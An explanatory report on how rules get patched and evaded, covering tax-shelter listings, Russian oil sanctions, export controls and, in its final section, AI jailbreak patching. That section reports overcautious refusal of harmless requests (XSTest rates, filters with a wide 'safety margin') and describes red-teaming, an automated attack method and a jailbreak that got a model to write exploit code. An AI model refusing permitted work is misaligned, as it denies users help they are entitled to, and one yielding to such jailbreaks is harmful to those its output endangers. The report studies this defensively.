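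Even if the cap has stopped most new deals, the IRS and the courts will be dealing with the old ones for years. *IRS to Open Office of Conservation Easements* (Bramwell, 2026) puts the number of pending cases at roughly 1,100. The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group critical of the IRS, counts over 700 in *New IRS Settlement Offer on Conservation Easements Faces Headwinds* and says that each takes about ten years. The IRS made a new settlement offer in May 2026. In August it gave up on uniform offers and set up a special office for these disputes because its earlier efforts had fallen short, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS shifts approach to conservation easement disputes*. Two promoters were sentenced in 2024 to 25 and 23 years in prison for selling more than $1.3 billion in fraudulent deductions, and have appealed their convictions.

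### How court rulings slowed the list

American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule can bind anyone. The IRS had skipped these steps for most listed transactions and issued only a notice. In 2022 three courts held that this was illegal, in cases about life insurance trusts, small insurance companies and conservation easements. In 2004 Congress had attached heavy penalties to listing, so the courts reasoned that a notice naming a new transaction created legal duties and needed the full procedure.

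The IRS warned that such a ruling would invalidate the entire list. In June 2024 a federal appeals court replied that 28 of the 34 entries predated the penalties, and that its decision concerned only the easement notice. McGovern and Brewer read the reasoning more broadly and think that, in practice, the IRS must now use formal regulations for anything it has listed since the penalties were introduced.

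In the easement cycle, the IRS proposed a replacement rule in December 2022 and completed it in October 2024, nearly eight years after the original notice. By then the cap, which was the structural fix, had been law for almost two years and had removed most of the deductions the rule was meant to expose. The new rule still matters for older deals and for gifts of land.

The IRS took more than eight years to get from its first notice to final regulations on small insurance companies that insure their owners' businesses. The process has taken even longer for basket options. The IRS proposed to list them by regulation in *Identification of Basket Contract Transactions as Listed Transactions* (2024), but in mid-2026 its public list still cited the 2015 notice.

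The IRS still lists individual schemes. In July 2026 it issued final regulations against one in which a taxpayer puts a business or other valuable property into a charitable trust (IRS, 2026). The trust sells the property and buys an annuity with the money. The taxpayer then claims that most of the annuity payments are tax-free, so that the gain on the property is never taxed.

The IRS also has a milder category, "transactions of interest", for deals that may involve tax avoidance. Taxpayers must report these too, but a new administration can drop the requirement. In January 2025 the IRS put certain partnership deals that shift the tax cost of assets between related parties in this category. Businesses found the rule burdensome. Fourteen months later, under the next administration, the agency proposed to scrap it, as Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Releases Proposed Rules, ‘Dirty Dozen’ Scams List*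 (2026) reports.

Public comment can reveal false positives before a rule takes effect. If the IRS had asked for comments first, it might not have had to replace its 2015 basket notices so quickly. But public comment also lets planners see the definition they will have to escape, often a year or two before it applies.

### Standards that look to substance and purpose

Long before the list, American courts could ignore a transaction that had no purpose or effect apart from saving tax. Congress wrote this "economic substance" doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a deal now counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. A deal that fails either test carries a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose it.

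Courts disagree about how to apply the words "where the doctrine is relevant". RSM's *Tax Court rejects basis play in Otay* contrasts two decisions. In *Patel*, the Tax Court held that judges must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before they apply the test. In *Liberty Global*, a district court treated relevance as part of the test, so the doctrine automatically applies to any deal that fails it. The Tax Court's reading gives taxpayers an extra chance to argue that Congress meant them to have the benefit. It also protects people who use a tax break as intended, since many breaks reward conduct that would make no sense without them.

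Well-advised taxpayers can prepare for the test. Avi-Yonah describes planners who write memos about a business purpose at the time of the deal, and who add a small chance of a large profit so that the deal seems to offer a real return. They can also present the shelter as one part of a larger transaction. When the Tribune media company sold the Chicago Cubs baseball team, it used a debt guarantee to avoid tax on the gain. The Tax Court looked at the sale as a whole, which obviously had a business purpose. The government would have had a much stronger case if the court had looked only at the guarantee.

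Avi-Yonah proposes a general anti-avoidance rule, a statute that lets the authorities cancel a tax benefit when a deal complies with the words of the law but defeats its purpose. He would model it on an American partnership rule from the 1990s. Critics predicted that the partnership rule would deter legitimate deals, but he sees no evidence of this after more than 25 years. His example is a popular way of taking partnerships public, which can save a single company hundreds of millions of dollars in tax and which the IRS has never challenged. But the example also weakens his case, since it raises the possibility that the rule has few false positives because the IRS hardly ever uses it.

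He also says that countries with general rules have far fewer shelters and much shorter tax laws, but he gives no figures. Those countries' experience is mixed. Canada adopted its rule in 1988, but its Supreme Court didn't decide the first two cases under it until 2005. The court stopped investors from using another company's losses, but it let a trust company keep its deductions from buying truck trailers and leasing them back. That deal was broadly similar to the leases that the IRS put on its list that year. A list would have been clumsier than the general rule, but it would have given more certainty about that deal.

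General rules need patches too. Australia's dates from 1981 and requires the tax office to show what the taxpayer would have done without the scheme. Some taxpayers won by arguing that without the scheme they would have done nothing, because the tax would have been too high, so the scheme hadn't saved them any tax. Parliament closed off that argument in 2013. In 2024, Canada added a penalty to its rule and extended the rule to deals in which avoiding tax is only one of the main purposes.

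The United Kingdom's rule, in force since 2013, has the highest threshold of the three. It applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must ask an independent panel for an opinion before using it. These safeguards protect ordinary tax planning, but they also put much clever planning beyond the rule's reach. If such a rule produces few cases, it may be deterring people, or officials may find it too hard to use. A count of cases can't show which explanation is right. Avi-Yonah's comparison of countries can't either, because the countries also differ in tax rates, audits and how much risk their tax advisers will take.

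### Using language models to find loopholes first

A tax authority would do better to find a shelter before promoters sell it. Language models, unlike the MIT simulation of audits, can work directly with the text of the law. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme asked models to check whether known strategies work, fill in missing steps, and devise strategies from scratch. They judged one of the resulting strategies to be entirely new.

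A single new strategy shows that such a search is possible, but not what share of loopholes it could find. Promoters can use the same models and sell a scheme within weeks, while the IRS now needs a year or more to list one. The government gains the advantage if it searches a bill before Congress passes it, as Mozilla could search new browser code before release. At that stage nobody has made money from the loophole, and closing it takes an amendment rather than a five-year fight against an industry with a lobbying budget.

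## Sanctions: lists of ships and firms, and what evaders did next

A tax authority can bill the taxpayer, but governments that want to cut Russia's oil income have no legal power over most of the people who handle the oil, because a cargo can go from a Russian port to an Indian refinery without passing through any place where Western law applies. They began with shipping, a part of the trade they did control.

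### The price cap and the fleet built to escape it

In December 2022 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the European Union capped the price of Russian crude oil, initially at $60 a barrel. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, explains the design. The coalition banned most direct imports into its own countries, but its companies could still carry, insure and finance Russian oil for other countries if the cargo sold below the cap. The aim was to reduce Russia's earnings per barrel while keeping its oil on the market so that world prices wouldn't jump.

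The cap could work only while Russia depended on Western ships and insurers, and it gave Russia a reason to stop relying on them. If the market price were $80 a barrel, a cargo of 700,000 barrels would earn $42 million at the $60 cap, but $49 million on a tanker outside the system, even if the buyer demanded a discount of $10 a barrel. The extra $7 million per voyage would pay for a $40 million second-hand tanker in six trips.

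Those numbers are invented, but the incentive was real. According to RUSI, the shadow fleet reportedly cost $14 billion to build, carries nearly 70% of Russia's seaborne crude and brings in about $85 billion a year. Two months of sales would equal the cost of the fleet, although sales are not profit. *What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?* (2026), from the KSE Institute, a research group in Kyiv, counts 862 tankers that have carried Russian oil since the start of 2023 without any link to the G7 and its partners.

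In September 2025, the EU and the United Kingdom lowered the cap to $47.60 without the United States. In the invented example, this raises the gain from evasion from $7 million to nearly $16 million a cargo. A lower cap hurts Russia only on the oil that still travels with Western help, and it gives Russia more reason to ship that oil without it. CREA, a Finnish think tank, estimated in its *September 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2025) that fully enforcing the new cap would have cut Russia's revenue that month by 17%, or about €1.5 billion.

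In 2026 war closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes, and oil prices rose. The EU's price cap, which by then followed the market automatically, would have risen too, so the EU froze the adjustment until July 2027, according to *21st package of sanctions* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

### What listing a ship does

The EU's ban on port calls and services has little direct effect on a listed tanker that wasn't using EU ports or services anyway. Listing works mostly through its effect on others, such as a flag registry that no longer wants the ship or a buyer who worries about the consequences of dealing with it.

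An American listing worries those people more because the United States can impose secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with a listed party even if no American takes part in the deal. A bank or refinery that handles oil from a listed tanker could itself be listed and lose access to the dollar. *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions*, a September 2026 commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives this threat as a likely reason why American listings have had much more effect than European ones.

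The lists now cover most of the fleet. By June 2026, at least one of six governments or blocs had listed 583 of the 862 tankers counted by the KSE Institute. After the institute removed ships that were out of service, had left the shadow fleet or had not carried Russian oil for a year, it found 194 that the EU could still list. Forty-six of those 194 had carried 83% of the group's oil.

New ships are also joining the Russian oil trade slowly. Seven entered in July 2026, according to CREA's *July 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026), and nine more in August. Only ten of the 16 had no owner or insurer in the G7 and its partners. The EU listed 46 ships in April and 41 in July. If both rates continue, it could run out of shadow tankers to list.

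Raghunandan and Katinas (2025) report in *November 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* that tankers already under sanctions still carried 65% of Russia's crude exports that month. Unlisted shadow tankers carried 7%, and ships with G7 links carried most of the rest. Ports in China and India kept accepting ships that the EU had listed, so Russia didn't need a new ship to replace each listed one. Evaders often had no need to switch to something the list had missed, which is the usual worry about an enumerative fix.

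### Changing flags

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it. That country is responsible for inspecting the ship, and other states generally may not board it on the high seas without permission. Many owners choose a country such as Panama, which registers foreign ships for a fee.

European diplomats pressed these registries, and Panama and others struck off hundreds of listed vessels. The ships moved to countries with weaker checks, including Cameroon and Sierra Leone. As those options narrowed, more ships began to sail under false flags, claiming a registration they didn't have or had obtained with forged papers. CREA found at least 18 such ships carrying Russian oil in September 2025. At the end of August 2026 there were 45, according to CREA's *August 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026). The two figures aren't directly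 comparable, since the first covers a whole month and the second a single date, but the practice has clearly continued.

A false flag is much riskier than a weak one, because a ship without a valid registration is stateless and loses the legal protection a flag gives. Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Sweden have each boarded and detained at least one shadow tanker. An owner who uses a false flag therefore risks losing the use of the ship and its cargo.

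Some owners then turned to Russia, which had avoided registering these ships until late 2025. In the best-known case, the tanker Bella 1 was renamed Marinera and registered in Russia while American forces were pursuing it. They boarded it anyway, and the American and British governments argued that a registration could not take effect during a pursuit. Boarding a ship that has openly flown the Russian flag since the start of its voyage would carry a far greater risk of a military clash.

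RUSI reads this sequence as a sign of strain, with some justification. Each move brought either a higher risk of seizure or more open Russian responsibility for old tankers that could cause a disastrous spill. New Russian registrations slowed after January 2026, perhaps because Russia didn't want that liability for the whole fleet. Some experts think instead that Russia was mainly trying to protect tankers from the American blockade of Venezuela. For the owner, though, the Russian flag is safer than a false flag, and it takes the ship even further from the Western insurers and certifiers through whom governments might have put pressure on it.

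### Listed ships before and after

The best evidence on how listing affects a ship comes from *The Impact of Shadow Tanker Designations* (Katinas, Hilgenstock and Pavytska, May 2026), which compared 144 ships listed only by the United States with 195 listed only by the EU. It grouped the ships without regard to other governments' listings, so an "EU-only" ship might also be on the British list. It tracked each ship over the 180 days before listing, the 180 days after, and a later 180-day period, leaving out the weeks in which traders could still finish existing contracts.

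| Crude oil | Before listing | First period after | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-listed ships: million barrels a day | 1.71 | 0.44 (down 74%) | 1.02 (down 40%) |
| US-listed ships: average voyage | 20 days | 38 days | 39 days |
| US-listed ships: voyages with a transfer at sea | 3% | 73% | 50% |
| EU-listed ships: million barrels a day | 2.06 | 1.53 (down 26%) | 1.02 (down 50%) |
| EU-listed ships: average voyage | 25 days | 30 days | 31 days |
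| EU-listed ships: voyages with a transfer at sea | 5% | 8% | 6% |

In a transfer at sea, two tankers moor side by side and one pumps its oil into the other. This lets a listed ship hand its cargo to a ship that the buyer's port will accept, and it makes the oil's origin harder to trace. The transfer also takes time. A ship whose voyages last 38 days instead of 20 can carry 47% less oil per day at sea, and Katinas and colleagues measured a drop of 45%.

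The recovery of the US-listed ships was therefore expensive. In the later period they carried 57% less oil per voyage day than before listing, but only 40% less in total, which implies that they spent about 40% more days on voyages. Somebody has to pay for the crews, the fuel and the extra ships.

The US-listed ships also went through the whole sequence of flags within a year. Before listing, 59% of their crude travelled under the Panamanian flag. In the first period after listing, 20% travelled under false flags linked to the Comoros and 27% under the Russian flag. By the later period, the Russian share had risen to 85% and false flags had fallen to 3%. Among the EU-listed ships, the Russian share reached only 1%. More of their oil went to small independent refineries in the Chinese province of Shandong, which are more willing to take risky cargoes at a discount.

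The American listings nearly ended the ships' trade in refined products such as diesel. Volumes fell by 77% at first and were 91% below the starting level in the later period. For the EU group, the falls were 55% and 64%.

Katinas and colleagues conclude that EU listings have the larger lasting effect on crude volumes, since 50% is more than 40%, but this looks shaky because only some of the ships had been listed long enough to have a later period. If the totals don't allow for this, part of the EU group's second fall may come from ships missing from the data. The EU group carried only 12% less per voyage day in the later period, so nearly all of the fall must come from fewer voyage days, which missing ships would also produce.

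The way ships are chosen for listing also affects the results. Governments list ships that have recently been busy, and the European Commission wants evidence that a ship has worked with Russian oil within the past year. Some of these ships would have carried less in the next six months even if they hadn't been listed. The study compares two groups of listed ships but has no group of similar unlisted ships, so the contrast between American and European listings is more reliable than the size of either effect. That contrast is still a little uncertain because the two authorities listed different ships at different times. But the rise in transfers at sea from 3% to 73% is far too large to be explained by how the ships were chosen.

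### The American effect fades

Brookings followed the US-listed ships for longer. Of the 216 ships on its US list, 134 appear in its data on tankers leaving Russian ports. Together they carried an average of 35 million barrels a month in 2023 and 2024. The Biden administration listed most of them in its last days in office, and in 2025 the average fell 80%, to 7 million. Volumes began to recover in 2026, most visibly in July.

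The two studies differ on when the recovery began. Katinas and colleagues find a large rebound within a year of listing, while the Brookings average for 2025 remains very low. Transfers at sea might explain part of the gap. A tanker that takes on Russian oil from another ship does not leave a Russian port with that oil, so it would not appear in the Brookings figures.

Brookings blames the recovery on weak enforcement. The American list of ships has not grown since January 2025, and the Trump administration has not punished anyone for dealing with the listed tankers in the Russian trade. Traders who feared secondary sanctions have had a year and a half to see that none came. Weak enforcement fits the timing, but so does the war with Iran, which made oil scarce and expensive. A refinery that would not risk its access to the dollar for a small discount might do so when other oil is hard to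 find. The American government also issued waivers for Russian oil already loaded on tankers, which gave buyers another reason to expect no punishment. The data can't separate these causes, and one summer is a short time to judge a trend by.

In either case, the friction depended on belief. The American listings had the same wording in July 2026 as in 2025, when they kept four-fifths of the oil off these ships.

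### Russia's exports and income

Exports can hold up when listed ships carry less oil, because other tankers can take the cargo. In the first period of the KSE study, the US-listed group carried 1.27 million fewer barrels a day, nearly a third of what Russia ships by sea. Russia's exports would have collapsed in 2025 if no other tankers had taken that oil. Instead, the volume of crude exports in the fourth year of the war was 6% above its level before the invasion, according to CREA figures in Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026).

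In October 2025 the United States also sanctioned Russia's two biggest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, giving their customers until 21 November to finish their business. Exporters rushed to ship oil before the deadline, and seaborne crude exports hit a record in October, according to *Russian crude exports hit record high in Oct* (Lin, 2025). In November they fell from 4.1 million barrels a day to 3.4 million in data from the company S&P Global, but by only 3% in CREA's data. Meanwhile, three new exporters had appeared in the shipping data, according to an International Energy Agency analysis reported by Oil & Gas Advancement. In July 2026 exports were 4.3 million barrels a day, 26% more than a year earlier (S&P Global, 2026). Some of that increase was crude that Russian refineries could not process.

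Russia's export income is a better measure of the sanctions' effect than its export volume, because the sanctions were meant to reduce what Russia earns. Until late 2025, that income was falling. Russia was selling its oil at a discount and earned less from it than before the invasion, despite exporting more. In November 2025 it earned €489 million a day from all fossil fuel exports, the lowest figure since the war began.

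Then the Hormuz crisis raised prices. Russia earned €683 million a day in July 2026 and €604 million in August. CREA estimates that the crisis added €31 billion to Russia's seaborne oil and gas revenue over six months, or about €170 million a day. This is more than the whole increase between November and August, so the rise is poor evidence that the sanctions got weaker. Likewise, a weak oil market probably caused some of the earlier fall.

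Sanctions affect the discount and the cost of shipping more directly. In November 2025 S&P Global quoted a European shipbroker as saying that an unsanctioned tanker could earn 30% more than the usual freight rate because it spared buyers legal risk. If such premiums were higher than before and lasted through changes in the oil price, they would be good evidence that each evasion costs more. So far the evidence fits steady attrition better than convergence, and the attrition seems to have weakened in 2026.

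### Putting pressure on buyers and banks

Secondary sanctions on refineries and banks come closer to a structural fix than a list of ships does. A trader can replace a tanker, a flag or a shell company within weeks, but a limited number of refineries can process Russian crude and a limited number of banks can handle the payments. A large refinery also can't relocate under a new name.

The United States has already used them in this way against Iran. The Treasury sanctioned a Chinese refinery, Shandong Shengxing Chemical, for importing more than $1 billion of Iranian oil, and named three recently listed tankers that had carried it. Brookings wants the United States to do the same to refineries and others who handle Russian oil, and to list the 524 tankers that are on the EU's or the UK's list but not its own. A bill proposed in 2026 would make listing those tankers easier by lowering the standard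 of evidence for ships that the EU or the UK has already listed.

A government can rely on the threat of sanctions without carrying it out only while buyers of Russian oil believe it. Sanctioning a big Indian or Chinese buyer would cause a diplomatic quarrel and might raise oil prices at home. A government is least willing to accept either when oil is scarce, which is also when Russia's customers have most to gain from ignoring the threat.

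The EU has also started to target buyers. On 16 November 2026 it sanctioned 113 people and organisations, including companies in the United Arab Emirates, China, Seychelles and Oman that buy Russian oil products (FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Energy Revenues* (2026)). Its July package had already allowed bans on dealings with refineries outside Russia that process Russian oil, beginning with one in Georgia. But these bans apply to companies under EU law, so they would probably have little effect on a refinery that sells all its fuel in China and has no European suppliers.

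The EU has gone further in its trade with Russia's neighbours by targeting a whole country. In April 2026 it banned exports of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan, because such goods were reaching Russia from there. Ropes & Gray's *The EU's 20th sanctions package against Russia* (2026) notes that the EU had held this power since June 2023 without using it. Evaders can no longer get around the controls by setting up another import company in Kyrgyzstan, but they can still try a different neighbour. The ban also stops honest Kyrgyz workshops from buying these tools from the EU.

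### A ban on maritime services

If the price cap fails because Russia can choose between Western ships and its own fleet, one answer is to take away the Western ships. In February 2026 the European Commission proposed banning all services for Russia's seaborne crude exports, whatever the oil's price. Western tankers, mostly from Greece, Cyprus and Malta, were then carrying over a third of those exports, according to Marine Link's *EU Proposes Sweeping Sanctions on Russian Crude Exports* (2026). EU officials told Euronews (2026) that the ban would close a loophole in the cap, which allows services for some tankers but not others.

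A full ban is easier to enforce than the cap, since an insurer no longer has to know what the buyer paid. But it gives up the cap's original aim of keeping the oil flowing at a low price. Greece and Malta objected that the business would move to shipowners outside the EU. Both have shipping industries to protect, but their objection has some basis, because the same thing happened after the cap. The ban's effect would depend on how fast Russia could replace the Western tankers, which were carrying about 0.8 million barrels a day in November 2025. This is presumably why the EU has also tried to restrict the supply of ships. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Sanctions* (2026), anyone in the EU who sells a tanker has had to check the buyer and put a "no Russia" clause in the contract since April 2026.

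The ban has not taken effect. In April 2026, the member states compromised by adopting a legal basis for it and leaving the start date to be set after coordination with the G7 (European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026)). RUSI thinks such coordination is unrealistic under the current American administration. The July package, the EU's latest, did not start the ban either. It was much weaker than the first draft after objections from Greece and other countries (i24NEWS's *EU agrees on sanctions package against Russia after Greece drops veto* (2026)), and it included an exemption letting a Greek company carry Russian liquefied gas to other countries after the EU stops importing it.

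Unlike a ship list, a services ban loses force the longer it is delayed, because every tanker that moves to the Russian register and every cargo covered by a non-Western insurer leaves less trade for the ban to stop. A ban in 2023 would have hit Russia when it had barely begun to assemble its own fleet, but it would also have risked the jump in oil prices that the cap was designed to avoid.

On 23 November 2026 the Commission proposed a 22nd package. It would list more than 70 further ships, cut about 60 Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment messaging system and ban all tankers insured in Russia, according to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026). All 27 member states still had to approve it. The insurance ban would cover a class of ships without naming them. The KSE Institute identified Russian insurance for 52 of the 166 shadow tankers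 it tracked in August, as FleetLeaks' *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers* (2026) reports. But the Commission has not defined "insured in Russia". If the definition depends only on where the insurer has its office, a Russian insurer could get around it by opening a subsidiary in another country. A ban from EU ports would also have little effect on ships that don't call there. S&P Global found no Russian-insured tankers among those unloading in the Netherlands in November, and one of its analysts expects little immediate effect from the ban.

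### Flag registries

RUSI would rather target ship registries than individual ships, because there are far fewer registries and a new one needs a government behind it. It proposes that the EU and the UK publish a list of high-risk registries, based on factors such as inspection results, the age of the fleet and how many sanctioned ships each has accepted. Banks and insurers could then refuse business with any ship under those flags. Permissive registries earn their money from fees, and they would lose customers if their flags made ships hard to insure.

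The second proposal uses the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Countries on its "grey list" face closer monitoring and want to get off it. Cameroon is on that list and has become a leading flag for shadow tankers, so the Task Force could make cleaning up the country's ship registry a condition for removal. The Task Force's sanctions mandate covers only UN sanctions, which means those on Iran and North Korea, but the same checks would catch many ships that carry Russian oil.

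Both proposals are lists of a kind, although a registry is much harder to replace than a ship. Neither would stop ships from flying false flags or joining the Russian register, and good registries would push more ships to do so. That shift would be an improvement only if navies keep boarding stateless tankers and Russia stays reluctant to register the rest.

### Subsidiaries and the 50% rule

Companies can escape a list more cheaply than ships can, because a new company costs little more than a registration fee. The American Entity List names foreign firms that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Until 2025 it didn't cover a firm's subsidiaries unless they were also listed. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the list, describes the resulting cycle. Listed firms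 could create new foreign companies to get round the restrictions, the agency spent much of its time adding those companies by name, and the firms could then create more.

In September 2025 the agency extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms. Their stakes are added together, so a company is covered if one listed firm holds 30% and another holds 25%. A listed firm can therefore no longer avoid the restrictions by setting up a new subsidiary, whatever its name or location. The Treasury has applied the same ownership test to its financial sanctions for many years.

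The obvious way around the rule is for a listed firm to hold 49% of a company and have a friendly partner hold the rest. The agency expected this and told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. It can also still list such a company by name. The listed firm has to give up half of the profits or trust its partner to pass them on secretly, which is a stronger deterrent than a registration fee.

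The burden falls on exporters, which used to check a customer's name against a list and would now have to find out who owns the customer, in countries where ownership is often secret. An exporter that gets it wrong is liable even if the mistake was honest. If it can't establish the ownership share, it has to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception that applies.

The rule had been in force for less than six weeks when the agency suspended it for a year in November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) records an extension of the suspension to 10 January 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links to the same truce. Meanwhile, the agency is back to naming subsidiaries one at a time, and any listed firm that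 expects the rule to return has had more than a year to rearrange its holdings. Nobody had shown that the rule didn't work. It became worth bargaining over because it restricted so many companies at once, whereas adding one more name to a list seldom matters enough to negotiate over.

### Chips just below the line

American controls on AI chips show how evasion works when a rule sets a numerical limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that met two thresholds, one for computing power and one for link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The link-speed threshold was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both, so the company made the A800 for China, with the same computing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government dropped the link-speed test and tightened the one for computing power. Nvidia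 then designed the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory, and was still very useful for running AI models. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 too.

The second redesign was worse for the buyer than the first, so the patches had some effect. But a Chinese company can rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that chips will be diverted from there to China. Many American-owned customers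 are exempt from this requirement.

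## AI refusals repaired one jailbreak at a time

After Nvidia redesigned its first restricted chip, the US government took a year to change the rule. An AI developer that learns of a new jailbreak can retrain a filter within days, which should help patches keep up with evasion. But a hasty repair can make a model refuse harmless requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. At that stage, it often answers a dangerous question as readily as any other. The developer then trains it on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers.

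Many developers add a training step called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Users never interact with the reward model, but if it gives high scores to a certain kind of harmful answer, training makes the language model more likely to give them such answers.

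After this training, the refusal policy exists in the model only as a tendency spread across billions of internal numbers, so a developer can't edit one line of it the way Congress can amend one line of a statute. To patch a jailbreak, the developer collects prompts on which it worked, adds them to the training data with the refusals it wants, retrains the model and tests it again. Retraining also changes how the model responds to prompts outside that data. Ideally, the model learns to refuse near variants of the jailbreak too, but if the training generalises badly, it refuses harmless requests that look similar.

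A filter is easier to patch than the main model because it is smaller. Retraining it takes less computing power and does not change the main model's other abilities.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft described an early version of this process for Phi-3, a family of small language models, in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). The developers prepared safety examples, trained the models on them, and used standard tests to choose a candidate version. A separate team then attacked the candidate. The developers used the test and attack results to identify its weaknesses and prepare new examples for the next round.

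Microsoft repeated this "break-fix" cycle several times and found that it dealt with many more risks than a single round of training usually does. On prompts the attacking team had used, the finished models produced 75% less harmful content on average than versions without the safety training. This large improvement was mostly against kinds of attack Microsoft already knew. The team had played users who simply ask for harmful content and users who try published jailbreaks and other common tricks, but not experts who invent new attacks.

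Microsoft also measured false positives with XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |

Microsoft concluded that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The top and bottom rows fit this well, but Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful requests than Phi-3-medium and only a fifth as many harmless ones. There may be a trade-off for any one method of training, but a better method can reduce both kinds of error.

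The Phi-3 models were open-weight, so anyone could download them and run them without Microsoft. Microsoft therefore had to finish the cycle before release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer can't patch a model it no longer hosts. Users can also cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off any filters. Microsoft's team later attacked a successor, Phi-3.5, whose refusals had carried over well from English to three other languages. One strategy spread over several messages still produced harmful content in all four languages.

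In 2025 Bullwinkel and colleagues, from the same Microsoft team, recommended break-fix cycles, which are repeated rounds of attacking and repairing a model, because a repair can introduce new risks. They expect this work never to be complete. They also found that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. If so, making models better at following instructions keeps creating loopholes even when each patch works.

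### Repairing the reward model too

Retraining the language model can fail if the reward model, which scores its answers during training, also misses the harm. The faulty scores may then push the language model back towards the harmful answer. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested and repaired both models.

In their method, an attacking model builds requests from a fixed set of ingredients and uses an ingredient more often after it has worked. Each attack tests whether the language model gives a harmful answer and whether the reward model fails to mark a harmful answer down. The researchers repair the reward model first, then use its corrected scores to retrain the language model.

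The attacks found a failure 63.5% of the time before the repair and 4.3% of the time in a second round after it. On HarmBench, a public test set written by other researchers, the share of completely safe answers rose from 75% to 95%, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of blocked prompts. Examples tailored to its own weaknesses also worked better than general ones. The model scored 91% on HarmBench after training on 2,000 tailored examples, compared with 88% after training on 10,800 general safety examples.

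The repair raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model wrongly refused from 7% to 10%. Its training data included harmless requests that look dangerous. When Liang and colleagues left those out, wrong refusals reached 19%, while safe answers on another test set, StrongREJECT, rose only from 97% to 99%.

Liang and colleagues think many of the remaining failures involve ambiguous requests, where reasonable people might disagree about whether answering does harm. Trying to remove all of these failures would typically make a model overcautious, so they would rather eliminate the clear failures and accept a small number of others.

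The 4.3% is still a poor guide to what a different attacker would achieve. In an invented example, 1,000 jailbreaks work against a model, and one attacker's methods can produce 600 of them. A repair stops 570 of those. This attacker now finds only 30, a twentieth as many, but 430 jailbreaks still work, and the repair makes no difference to someone whose methods produce the other 400. In the Go experiments, nine rounds of repair left a similar gap, which only a new attacker revealed.

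ARES attacks only with single text messages, and Liang and colleagues say they did not design it to stop some other known families of jailbreak. The model they repaired has 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. The HarmBench result is some evidence of how the repaired model holds up against other attackers, but the test is a fixed list that nobody adapted to that model.

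### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a single jailbreak took one of the world's most capable models off the market. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. A small number of trusted organisations received Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity, while the public received Claude Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used.

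Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filters had an unusually large "safety margin". They blocked many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, to make it less likely that a dangerous one would get through. With such a margin, a jailbreak can get past the filter and unlock only harmless material that the developer had blocked as a precaution.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards and got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable or Mythos (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic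 could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers inside and outside the company had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called the reported jailbreak narrow and said it suspected that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

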